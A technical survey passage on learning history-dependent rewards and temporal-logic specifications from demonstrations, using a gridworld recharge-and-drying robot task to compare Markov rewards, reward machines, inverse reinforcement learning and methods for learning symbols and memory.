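A position-only reward can still get the robot to obey the rule if the reward on the brown tile is large enough. The robot then always goes there first, wet or dry, and only wastes some time. This fails if the way from brown to yellow leads back across $x$, because a robot that chooses by position alone would turn round at $x$ and head for brown again.

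One extra bit in the state can record whether the robot is wet. It becomes 1 when the robot steps on blue, becomes 0 when it steps on brown, and otherwise stays the same. The 8-by-8 grid then has 128 states instead of 64. To make a wet robot dry off first, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for reaching yellow with the bit at 0 and nothing for reaching it with the bit at 1. This is an ordinary reward function that an ordinary planner can maximise. The position-only version failed because it lacked memory, not because its rewards were numbers.

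Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory for the drying rule, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. A specification needs the second bit because it accepts or rejects the whole trace, so an early breach must stay recorded until the end. A reward function can apply a penalty when the breach happens and needs no record of it afterward.

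### What Markov rewards can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such rewards can capture three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces of a fixed length. For each kind, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. The two robots are an example for traces, since no Markov reward can make the obedient traces equally good and the disobedient one worse.

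One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state. Either action can go with either state, so two policies are acceptable. A reward that made both policies optimal would make both actions optimal in each state, so the forbidden policies, which use the same action in both states, would be optimal too. A reward also can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state is just a pair of coordinates. If slips can carry the agent to any cell, the same argument applies. All four directions would have to be optimal in every cell, so zigzagging would be optimal too.

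These cases are hand-picked, so Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to score higher than all the others and did not have to tie with each other. The reward that always sends the robot to brown is a compromise of this sort, because it favours one obedient route over another for no good reason.

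They also found a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any given task and finite environment and uses a linear program to either return a reward that works or establish that none exists.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the theorem concerns only rewards that are Markov in the same states that the environment uses. One of the counterexamples has little to do with memory, since it involves a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues deliberately set aside history-dependent rewards, partly because they doubted that anyone could learn them, given how quickly the number of possible histories grows with length.

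### The cost of remembering everything

The obvious way to make a reward depend on earlier events is to include the whole history in the state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) illustrates how much data this can involve, even on a 4-by-4 grid. In its example, a robot patrols four rooms and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. There were 382,000 histories of up to nine steps. The method looks for pairs of histories after which the robot behaves differently in the same place. It found 414 million such pairs, which took almost 25 gigabytes to store.

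The number of possible histories grows exponentially, because each extra step multiplies it by roughly the number of places the robot could go next. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this by its established name, the curse of history. Arnold and colleagues pointed out that using histories as states also makes learning harder, because such states never recur.

The drying rule depends only on whether the robot is wet. The rest of that history, such as how long the robot has been walking and which route it took, is irrelevant. The aim is to work this out from the rule itself, without relying on a programmer to notice it.

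### Getting the memory out of the formula

Planning researchers worked on this well before anyone tried to learn such rules from demonstrations. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe several ways to turn a history-dependent reward, written in past-time temporal logic, into an ordinary MDP. All the translations of past-time formulas that they describe rely on one equivalence:

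$$a\ S\ b \;\equiv\; b \,\vee\, \big(a \wedge \text{previously}(a\ S\ b)\big).$$

"$a$ since $b$" is true now if $b$ is true now, or if $a$ is true now and "$a$ since $b$" was true one step ago. So the only past information the program needs is the previous value of "$a$ since $b$", which it stores as a single bit and updates as the robot moves.

Applied to the drying rule, $H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\ S\ \text{brown})\big)$, this gives three bits. Let $e$ record whether the robot has ever been on blue, $d$ whether it has stayed off blue since its last visit to brown, and $k$ whether it has kept the rule so far. At each step,

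$$\begin{aligned}
e_t &= \text{blue}_t \vee e_{t-1},\\
d_t &= \text{brown}_t \vee (\neg\text{blue}_t \wedge d_{t-1}),\\
k_t &= k_{t-1} \wedge \neg(\text{yellow}_t \wedge e_t \wedge \neg d_t).
\end{aligned}$$

At the outset, $e$ and $d$ are false and $k$ is true. Here is what happens on a walk through the water:

| Tile | $e$ | $d$ | $k$ | The robot is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | no | no | yes | dry |
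| blue | yes | no | yes | wet |
| plain | yes | no | yes | wet |
| brown | yes | yes | yes | dry |
| yellow | yes | yes | yes | dry |

If the robot skips the brown tile, $d$ is still "no" when it gets to yellow, so $k$ turns to "no" and stays there.

Three bits have eight combinations, but the automaton needs only three states. The robot is wet exactly when $e$ is true and $d$ is false. The other three combinations of $e$ and $d$ merge into one state, "dry", because they lead to the same verdict whatever happens next. All the combinations in which $k$ is false merge into "failed". Adding the requirements to reach yellow and avoid red gives the automaton from earlier, with the states dry, wet, done and failed.

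The automaton isn't always so small. A formula about what was true exactly ten steps ago needs ten bits, or 1,024 combinations, because the automaton has to store what was true at each of the last ten steps. Thiébaux and colleagues note that in the worst case the number of distinctions is exponential in the length of the formula. Temporal logic avoids the curse of history only for rules that need little memory, though many rules people care about seem to need little.

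### Joining the automaton to the grid

The product of the automaton and the MDP can now be built up pair by pair:

1. Take the robot's starting tile and let the automaton process its label. On a plain tile, this gives the pair (start, dry).
2. For that pair and each action, look up in the MDP where the robot might land and with what probability.
3. Let the automaton process the label of each landing tile. The landing tile and the new automaton state form a new pair, which gets the landing tile's probability.
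4. Do the same for every new pair until no more turn up.

Suppose the robot is dry and tries to move east onto a plain tile, but the wind might blow it onto a blue tile below instead. It lands on the plain tile with probability 31/32, which gives the pair (plain tile, dry), and on the blue tile with probability 1/32, which gives (blue tile, wet). The pair (blue tile, dry) never occurs, so the program builds only some of the 256 conceivable pairs on the 8-by-8 grid.

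Tile $x$ is now two states, $(x, \text{dry})$ and $(x, \text{wet})$. The difference $V_B - V_Y$ can be negative in one and positive in the other, which was impossible when $x$ was a single state, so the planner can send the dry robot to yellow and the wet one to brown. A policy for the expanded MDP corresponds to a history-dependent policy on the original grid, and Thiébaux and colleagues show that the two have the same expected value.

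These steps work with any automaton that processes the same labels, even one that doesn't come from a formula. The automaton can also output rewards.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a finite automaton that does this. In its simple form, a reward machine consists of a finite set $U$ of memory states, a starting state $u_0$, a set $F$ of terminal states and two functions,

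$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of propositions and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ the set of all possible labels. Given the current memory state and the latest label, $\delta_u$ returns the next memory state and $\delta_r$ the reward. For the recharge task, the machine could look like this:

| Memory state | Label | Next state | Reward |
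|---|---|---|---|
| dry | blue | wet | 0 |
| dry | yellow | end | 1 |
| wet | brown | dry | 0 |
| wet | yellow | end | 0 |
| dry or wet | red | end | 0 |

Anything else leaves the memory state unchanged and gives zero reward. The product with the MDP works as before. The reward is now Markov over pairs of an environment state and a memory state, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also states. A reward machine with one memory state is an ordinary Markov reward, so reward machines generalize Markov rewards.

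Reward machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe, so they cannot keep a count that grows without bound, such as how many times the robot has visited a tile. Temporal logic is more restricted. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of rewarding an even number of states throughout which a proposition $p$ holds. No formula in their past-time logic can express this, but a reward machine can, by tracking whether the number so far is odd or even.

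In the other direction, *Skill Machines* (2022) describes how to convert an LTL formula into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when the trace reaches an accepting state and 0 otherwise. This works for formulas that correspond to regular languages, including LTL over finite traces. But the conversion can change which policy is best if later rewards are discounted. Suppose one plan satisfies the formula with probability 0.90 after five steps and another with probability 0.95 after ten. The second plan is more likely to satisfy the formula, but with a discount factor of 0.9, its expected reward is about 0.33, compared with 0.53 for the first. *Skill Machines* avoids this conflict by assuming that actions have deterministic outcomes.

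Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and proved that reward machines and LTL can each express a task that the other cannot. They judged each by whether it could reproduce a ranking of all policies. Their comparison assumes infinite traces and policies that depend only on the current state.

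### Inferring the memory from behaviour

Behaviour contains evidence about which part of the history is relevant, although Arnold and colleagues held that IRL cannot identify it. If the robot sometimes goes from $x$ to yellow and sometimes to brown, and its choice correlates with whether it has been in the water, then histories with and without water must lead to different memory states.

Shehab and colleagues turn this into a search method. If the robot behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, that pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a solver looks for a machine that satisfies every constraint. In one task, the robot had to go back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The method recovered the memory states and the grouping of the cells, up to renaming. (In their 2025 version, the labels were known in advance.)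 However, the method was given the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after every history of up to nine steps, which is far more information than a few demonstrations provide.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, work from demonstrations. They keep Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model and replace the state $s$ with the pair $(s, u)$:

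$$\Pr(a \mid s, u, R) = \frac{e^{\,\alpha Q^*((s,u),\,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,\alpha Q^*((s,u),\,b)}}.$$

The learner doesn't observe $u$, but it can compute $u$ for any candidate machine $R$ by running $R$ on the labels seen so far. For each candidate, the problem then becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL on a product MDP.

The search is harder than it was for reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir could average the rewards they sampled, but nobody knows what the average of two machines would be. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine by simulated annealing, a random search that often accepts worse candidates at first and rarely does so later. Starting from a random machine, the program changes some transitions and rewards at random and moves from the current machine $R_1$ to the new one $R_2$ with probability

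$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\Pr(D \mid R_2)}{\Pr(D \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T} \frac{\Pr(R_2)}{\Pr(R_1)}\right),$$

where $D$ is the demonstrations and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. They first tried changing one entry at a time, but the search got stuck, because escaping from a bad machine often takes several changes at once. The temperature matters because they set $\alpha$ to 50, so that an action worth just 0.1 more is about 150 times as likely. Over thousands of steps, the likelihoods of two similar machines can then differ enormously. The prior favours transitions that pay nothing and leave the memory state unchanged.

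The learner discovers what to remember, but someone must specify the number of memory states and the list of possible reward values beforehand.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds. The first is the recharge task. In the second, an agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office without stepping on any decorations. In the third, one coffee maker produces weak coffee, worth 1 on delivery, and another produces strong coffee, worth 2. For each gridworld, they ran the search three times and kept the best machine it found. They then computed the optimal policy for that machine and averaged the reward over 100 episodes.

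| | Recharge | Coffee | Two kinds of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory states (given) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstration episodes | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Candidates sampled per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Demonstrator's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Error in the learned machine | no rule against recharging wet | none | one wrong transition |

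The learner can outperform the demonstrator because the demonstrator's choices were noisy, while the learner optimises the reward it has inferred. With two kinds of coffee, it correctly recovered the values 2 and 1. It got only one transition wrong, the one for stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, and an optimal agent avoids that step.

The recharge result is less impressive than its perfect score suggests. The learned machine rewards recharging and does not reward touching lava, but it omits the drying rule, even though the learner had enough memory to represent it. The demonstrator rarely recharged while wet, so the traces contained little evidence of the rule. The omission did not lower the score because the best path has no water on it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' 2017 method did recover the rule, but it was given the other two requirements.

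Topper and colleagues write that their method compares favourably with the 2017 search, but they did not run that search. It requires working out which specifications imply which others. Allowing every machine of a given size produces millions of candidates and trillions of pairs, which they estimated would take weeks or months to process. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't apply to *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, which builds automata from labelled examples. Topper and colleagues do not mention that paper. They also did not run memoryless IRL, but they cited Memarian and colleagues' 2020 finding that it often earns no reward on such tasks.

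### What a single formula cannot say

A specification can only accept or reject, so it can't express that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak. Suppose the agent might drop the coffee on the way, and has a 90% chance of delivering weak coffee. If its chance with strong coffee is 60%, it should choose strong, since $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ is more than $0.9$. If the chance is only 40%, it should choose weak, since $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ is less than $0.9$. No formula about which coffee arrives gets both cases right. A formula that accepts either coffee makes weak the better choice in both cases, because weak is more likely to arrive. A formula that accepts only one kind makes that kind the better choice in both cases, and a formula that accepts neither gives no reason to choose between them.

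Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that an agent trying to "win the race" will run as fast as it can, and a short calculation supports this. If each step carries a chance $h$ of losing, an agent that needs $k$ steps wins with probability $(1-h)^k$. With $h = 0.01$, that is about 37% for 100 steps and 61% for 50. A reward of 1 at the finish line with a discount factor of $1-h$ has exactly the same value, so here the Boolean goal and the numerical reward lead to the same behaviour.

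The same method works for coffee only if someone adds an artificial coin toss to the environment. The coin is tossed whenever weak coffee arrives, and the delivery counts as a success only on heads. The chance of success is then $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for weak coffee, against 0.6 or 0.4 for strong, so the agent chooses correctly in both cases. The coin's bias is the ratio between the two rewards. The learner can observe the risk of losing a race, because that risk is already part of the environment, but would have to infer the coin's bias from the demonstrator's choices. IRL solves the same problem when it infers the ratio directly.

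A better solution is to use more than one formula and attach a number to each. Thiébaux and colleagues specify rewards this way, as pairs $(f : r)$ that give a reward of $r$ at every step where $f$ is true of the history so far. The pairs "strong coffee has just arrived: 2" and "weak coffee has just arrived: 1" would specify the rewards for this task. Similarly, Hyde and Santos (2024) write in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* that where rewards are complex, a learner needs several automata that only accept or reject, but only one reward machine. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020), an agent that finds a map, hires a guide, digs up a treasure and sells it to a jeweller earns 10, 70, 95 and 180 for the four steps in that order. If it goes from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it earns 10 for the map and nothing for the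 other two steps. A single reward machine can represent these rewards, which depend on history and vary in size.

### How much of the advantage is due to logic

Expressing tasks like drying off requires memory of earlier events, and a reward can express them if its states include the events that matter. A single Boolean formula can only accept or reject a behavior, but attaching numbers to several formulas removes this limit.

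Temporal logic offers a compact way to choose the memory. The drying rule fits on one line, and its translation determines the number of memory states and what they mean. Topper and colleagues had to supply the number of states themselves and then search through millions of machines, most of which match no rule a person would think of. A grammar that generates 930 short formulas leaves far fewer candidates to search, but it helps only if the true rule is among them. Neither a formula nor a machine of this kind can keep track of an unlabeled event, so a learner without labels for the water tiles cannot represent being wet.

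## The vocabulary each method must be given

Suppose a designer labels the yellow, red and blue tiles of the recharge grid but forgets the brown ones. The robot can still walk over a brown tile, but the labelling function returns the empty set there, as it does on plain ground. Now compare two walks. In one, the robot crosses water, a plain tile and a brown tile, and then recharges. The other has a plain tile in place of the brown one, so the robot recharges wet. Both walks produce the label sequence

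$$\emptyset,\ \{\text{blue}\},\ \emptyset,\ \emptyset,\ \{\text{yellow}\}.$$

The truth of a formula depends only on this sequence, so any formula over "yellow", "red" and "blue" accepts both walks or rejects both. The drying rule is therefore not in the hypothesis class, the set of formulas the learner can return, and the learner can't infer it however many demonstrations it is given.

### What the learner returns without "brown"

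The learner will still return something, and the 2017 scoring rule lets us work out what. Say the robot already knows that it must reach yellow and avoid red, and that each episode ends at the first recharge. Random actions achieve this in 10% of episodes: in 5% the robot stays out of the water, in 1% it gets wet and dries off, and in 4% it recharges wet. The demonstrator always dries off after getting wet. With five demonstrations, the scores $e^{5\,\mathrm{KL}}$ are:

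| Demonstrations that go through water | "Never recharge after water" | "Get wet before recharging" | No extra rule | Drying rule (needs "brown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 3,200,000 | excluded | 100,000 | 1,286,000 |
| 1 of 5 | 13,800 | 2 | 100,000 | 1,286,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 13,800 | 100,000 | 1,286,000 |
| 5 of 5 | excluded | 3,200,000 | 100,000 | 1,286,000 |

("Excluded" means that the demonstrator would be doing worse than chance.)

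If the demonstrator never gets wet, "never recharge after water" fits every demonstration. In this setting the rule amounts to "never touch blue", and it would be chosen over the drying rule even if the vocabulary included "brown". A robot that has learned it and is then blown into the water can no longer satisfy its specification, so all actions are equally good under that specification, including walking into the lava.

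A single demonstration of drying eliminates this rule, because the demonstrator recharged after touching water. The best remaining choice is no extra rule, and a robot that plans without one will recharge while wet. If the vocabulary had included "brown", the method would have inferred the drying rule from the same five demonstrations.

A conscientious teacher might go through the water every time to show the drying. All five traces then fit "get wet before recharging", and the robot learns to look for water. Here too, the method would not choose the drying rule, so mixing wet and dry demonstrations works better.

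A richer grammar can make the mistake harder to spot. If the demonstrator always took at least three steps to dry off, the rule "no recharging within three steps of water" fits every demonstration and is tighter than no rule. A robot could satisfy it by pacing on plain tiles and then recharging while still wet.

### Labels that are wrong

A labelling function may include "brown" and still apply it incorrectly. Suppose the sensor misses the brown tile in one demonstration of drying. That trace now looks like a robot recharging while wet, and the drying rule's score falls from 1,286,000 to about 6,700, well below the score of 100,000 for adding no rule.

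Most of the methods so far assume that this never happens. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* drops the assumption and treats each sensor reading as evidence about what took place. Take a sensor that fires on 90% of brown tiles and on 5% of other tiles, on a grid where 3% of the robot's steps land on brown. When it fires, the probability that the tile is really brown is

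$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.03}{0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.97} \approx 36\%.$$

The program then looks for a reward machine that agrees with as many low-uncertainty traces as possible. Agents using the learned machines did about as well as agents using handcrafted ones. But they learned by trial and error and could see whether each episode had reached the goal, information that a learner with only demonstrations lacks.

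Neither this method nor the label flips in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* can add a proposition that nobody listed. Recent robot work still takes the list as given. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), people label the demonstrations with a fixed set of propositions, and any formula a user later gives the robot can use only those propositions.

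### Reward features have the same problem

Inverse reinforcement learning also depends on the vocabulary it is given. Abbeel and Ng's learner finds weights for a list of features, and it can't weight a feature that is missing from the list. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that expecting a complete list is often unrealistic, and treats incomplete features as a separate problem in which the learner must find the features as well as the reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because cups should stay close to the table. If the robot has no feature for the distance to the table, it will treat the push as evidence about something else. They add that a designer who chooses quadratic costs, temporal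 logic or neural networks likewise assumes that the chosen class contains what the person wants.

On the recharge task, a linear reward needs a more specific vocabulary than a formula does. In their 2017 comparison, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave IRL the features "red", "yellow" and "is wet". Writing the "is wet" feature requires knowing that blue tiles wet the robot and brown ones dry it. The specification learner received only the four colours and had to work out the connection.

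Even "is wet" may not be enough. Put a wet robot one step from yellow and two steps from brown, and let the episode end when it recharges. With weights $w_y > 0$ for yellow and $w_{\text{wet}}$ for being wet, the two routes are worth

$$\text{straight to yellow: } w_y + w_{\text{wet}}, \qquad \text{by way of brown: } w_{\text{wet}} + \gamma^k w_y,$$

where $k$ is at least 2. The weight on wetness cancels, so the direct route wins by $w_y(1-\gamma^k)$ however heavily the reward penalises being wet. The designer could fix this with a feature for "on yellow while wet", but at that point the designer has more or less written the rule. Logical operators can combine simple propositions into a condition like this one, whereas a linear reward can only add its features up. Features have an advantage of their own in that they can be graded. Distance to the car in front is a perfectly good feature,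 but it only becomes a proposition once someone picks a threshold.

A long list of features creates a different problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a demonstrator may ignore a feature because it doesn't matter or because they weren't paying attention to it, and demonstrations alone can't show which. Its robot explains which features remain unclear and asks for more demonstrations. This would presumably help with propositions too, since a robot that had never seen its teacher get wet could ask what to do about water.

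Bobu and colleagues try to detect when something is missing from the vocabulary. Their demonstrator model has a parameter $\beta$ that works like Ramachandran and Amir's $\alpha$, where 0 means random actions. Most methods fix this parameter in advance, but theirs estimates it along with the objective. If $\beta$ is low for every candidate objective, the robot should treat this as a sign that none of them explains the person's input well, and give that input less weight.

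On the grid without "brown", the 2017 specification score would not reveal that the vocabulary is incomplete, because every trace satisfies "reach yellow and avoid red". A learner that modelled individual actions would detect repeated detours that this specification doesn't explain. Those detours could indicate that the vocabulary lacked something, but they would not identify the missing term.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when a person wants something outside the hypothesis class but some hypothesis in it still fits the person's actions fairly well. The robot then mistakes the remaining mismatch for noise. This happens more often with expressive hypothesis classes, and only much more human input resolves it.

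The usual way to avoid choosing features is to use a neural network as the reward. If the network's input is a picture of the grid, the brown tiles are in the picture and nobody has to list them. But the learner must fit thousands of weights instead of three, so it needs more demonstrations, and a reader can't tell from any single weight how the reward treats brown. The network doesn't supply memory either, so a single picture is enough only if wetness is visible in it.

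The criticism that logic methods need a hand-made vocabulary is fair, but it applies equally to linear IRL. Logic methods can also learn some or all of their symbols, just as IRL can use a neural network to learn features. The methods below do this to different degrees, and the more they learn, the harder it is for a person to tell what the symbols mean.

### Regions and thresholds

The method in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) learns where each proposition holds, but the designer chooses how many propositions there are and which coordinates they refer to. As *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) explains, each proposition in the experiments holds inside a box, such as "the gripper is between these limits in $x$, $y$ and $z$". In three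 dimensions, the method must learn six numbers per proposition.

The evidence comes from assuming that the demonstrator satisfies the formula at a low cost, for instance by taking a short path. If the path bends where a straight line would have had a lower cost, something must have required the bend, probably the edge of a region. Chou and colleagues express this through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test of whether a small change could lower a path's cost without breaking a constraint.

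The program also uses cost to choose the formula. It proposes a short formula and searches for a path that satisfies it at a clearly lower cost than the demonstration. If it finds one, the formula doesn't explain the demonstrator's extra effort, so the program rejects the formula and tries another. The lower-cost path serves as a negative example, so nobody has to demonstrate spilling the drink.

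On the recharge grid, a wet robot's path to yellow bends at a brown tile, so a learner of this kind could place a region there without needing a label. But the designer would have to allow for one more region than they knew about. Boxes also suit places better than colours, because each brown tile scattered over the grid would need its own box.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. Given one demonstration, the method swapped two of the names and returned a formula that required the quadrotor to visit $p_4$ and avoid $p_1$, although $p_4$ was meant to be the building. Anyone who relied on the intended names would think the quadrotor was supposed to fly into the building. The symbols still have a meaning here, but a reader has to plot each box to see what is inside it. With two or more demonstrations, the method recovered the right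 formula.

Chou and colleagues also used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, to teach a simulated robot arm to prepare a drink. This time they supplied approximate regions, as a vision system might, and added two irrelevant ones. Both demonstrations passed through one of the irrelevant regions, but the method left it out of the learned formula because passing through it had not lengthened the path. For this method at least, including a few unnecessary propositions seems to do less harm than omitting a necessary one.

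Signal temporal logic leaves even less to the learner, which only fits a threshold to a signal the designer has named, such as speed. The result is easy to read, since "speed below 30" refers to a named signal with a unit, but the demonstrations may not determine the number. Chou and colleagues tested TeLEx, an earlier program that chooses thresholds to fit the demonstrations as tightly as possible, on a path that detours through a box on its way to a goal. The formula was "eventually be in the box", with most of the box's limits unknown. Repeated runs returned different boxes, because the path only has to enter the box once and a box can fit tightly around it in several places. The method that accounted for why the path was longer than necessary found the right box.

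Besides the vocabulary, a learner may need a template for the shape of the formula. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) remove the template by having a genetic algorithm build formulas with adjustable parameters, while reinforcement learning searches for the best behaviour under each. They transferred the learned constraints to a real robot that puts a peg into a shallow hole. Removing the template would not have helped the learner without "brown", however, because no formula, whatever its shape, can refer to an unlabelled tile.

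### Formulas about objects

Propositions have no internal structure, so a propositional learner treats "checkpoint 1" and "checkpoint 2" as unrelated symbols even if both checkpoints are yellow. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses the task "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited, so two checkpoints need four states and ten need 1,024. *FORM* instead writes the condition on the edge of the machine in first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists". A single edge labelled "for all $X$, if $X$ is yellow, the agent has visited $X$" is then enough for the yellow checkpoints.

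The learner collects its predicates from the observations, so it doesn't need a list of them in advance. If the labelling function reports the colour of every object, "brown" enters the vocabulary even if nobody thought it mattered. Somebody still has to write a labelling function that reports colours, but that is easier than guessing which colours the task depends on.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) applies a similar idea to human demonstrations. The objects may differ between demonstrations, but they must belong to the same known classes. To determine whether a person intended a pattern, the method checks how often the pattern appears in arrangements made without the specification. This applies the earlier comparison with random behaviour to finished arrangements.

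Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, go below the level of predicates. In their language a proposition can be a piece of arithmetic over the variables of the state. A warehouse robot has picked up the right box if

$$(x-x_o)^2 + (y-y_o)^2 < r^2 \ \wedge\ \text{id} = \text{H123} \ \wedge\ \text{weight} < 10,$$

and a general-purpose solver evaluates this directly. They object that the usual labelling function is a black box: a reader sees the proposition "at the box" and has to trust that some piece of code computes it correctly. Here the definition is part of the formula, so a reader can check it.

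Olivieri and colleagues use the language to specify rewards, not to infer them from behaviour. Inferring them would be much harder because the learner would have to search over arithmetic expressions as well as temporal operators. The language also still needs a vocabulary, at the level of state variables. "Brown" can't be defined if the state has no variable for tile colour.

### Symbols learned from rewards

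All of these methods start from labels, named variables or coordinates. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, start from raw observations and train a symbol detector and an automaton together. The detector is a neural network that takes the current observation, which may be an image, and returns a probability for each symbol. The automaton also works with probabilities. If $\tilde p_j$ is the probability of symbol $j$ and $\mathcal{T}_j$ is the table of transitions for that symbol, the probabilities of the memory states change from $\tilde q$ to

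$$\tilde q\,' = \sum_j \tilde p_j \,(\tilde q \cdot \mathcal{T}_j).$$

Suppose the robot is known to be dry, and the detector gives the next tile a 70% chance of being blue and a 30% chance of being plain. The machine then gives a 70% chance that the robot is wet. If the tile after that has a 90% chance of being brown and a 10% chance of being plain, the chance that the robot is wet drops to 7%. All these quantities vary smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust the detector, the transitions and the rewards together until the machine predicts the rewards the agent received. This avoids the difficulty of searching over formulas, which provide no gradient.

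Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks, with either the agent's coordinates or a 64-by-64 image as input. It generally collected more reward than agents that used a recurrent neural network for memory, especially when the task included something to avoid. They gave the method the correct number of symbols, an assumption they call unrealistic. The method also learns from observed rewards, so it cannot yet infer a demonstrator's intent from behaviour alone.

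Dewidar and Umili describe the learned automaton as far more explainable than a recurrent network because it is small. But an edge labelled "symbol 3" explains little until someone finds out what triggers that symbol. Training can't give the symbol a name, because swapping symbols 2 and 3 throughout the machine leaves every predicted reward the same. The results they report are the rewards earned in training, which don't show whether a person could match the symbols to the objects.

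An agent can learn what the names in a formula refer to if people supply the formula and rewards. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the formula and lets it learn the detector from images and from rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure. If the formula requires an egg, then a pickaxe, then a door, only one assignment of names to objects predicts the rewards. The formula "visit the egg and the apple in either order" would not distinguish those two objects, but training on many formulas can.

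*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach and trains the detectors on trajectories that already have the correct labels, so "red" means whatever the labeller meant by it. In both papers, the words keep their meaning because someone provided them. Both also give the agent its task as a formula or a reward machine, so the agent doesn't have to infer what a demonstrator wants.

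### Labels and memory from behaviour alone

Shehab and colleagues do work from behaviour, and without labels, rewards or memory states. They turn the search described earlier into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false meets a list of constraints. There are two sets of unknowns:

$$b_{jpi} = 1 \text{ if label } p \text{ takes memory state } i \text{ to } j, \qquad \mathbf{L}_{pk} = 1 \text{ if cell } k \text{ has label } p.$$

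Each cell must have exactly one label, and each combination of label and memory state must have exactly one successor. For any guess at the unknowns, the solver can combine the two sets into a matrix $M_k$ that describes what a visit to cell $k$ does to the memory. A history $\tau$ through cells $k_1, \dots, k_t$ then ends in the memory state

$$v_\tau = M_{k_t} \cdots M_{k_1} v_0,$$

where $v_0$ marks the starting state. Every pair of histories after which the demonstrator behaves differently in the same place adds the constraint $v_\tau \neq v_{\tau'}$.

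Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of cells and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of memory states. When the true machine and a learned one run side by side, the cell and the two memory states together have at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations. A longer history must therefore repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop changes neither machine's final state. So if a pair of long histories exposes an error in the learned machine, a shorter pair exposes it too.

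For a 4-by-4 grid and four memory states, the bound is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps. Shehab and colleagues listed every history, which they describe as infeasible beyond 10 steps. Nine steps happened to be enough in their two tasks.

To reach longer histories, they choose which ones to ask about. The program keeps a sample of the machines that still fit and looks for a pair of histories on which they split evenly, so that half of them predict the same memory state after both histories and half predict different ones. It then looks up how the demonstrator would act after each. If the actions differ, about half of the sampled candidates drop out. If they don't, the program learns nothing, because a demonstrator can act the same way in two different memory states. For the task of patrolling four rooms, the savings were large:

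| | Every history | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs that lead to different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Storage for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

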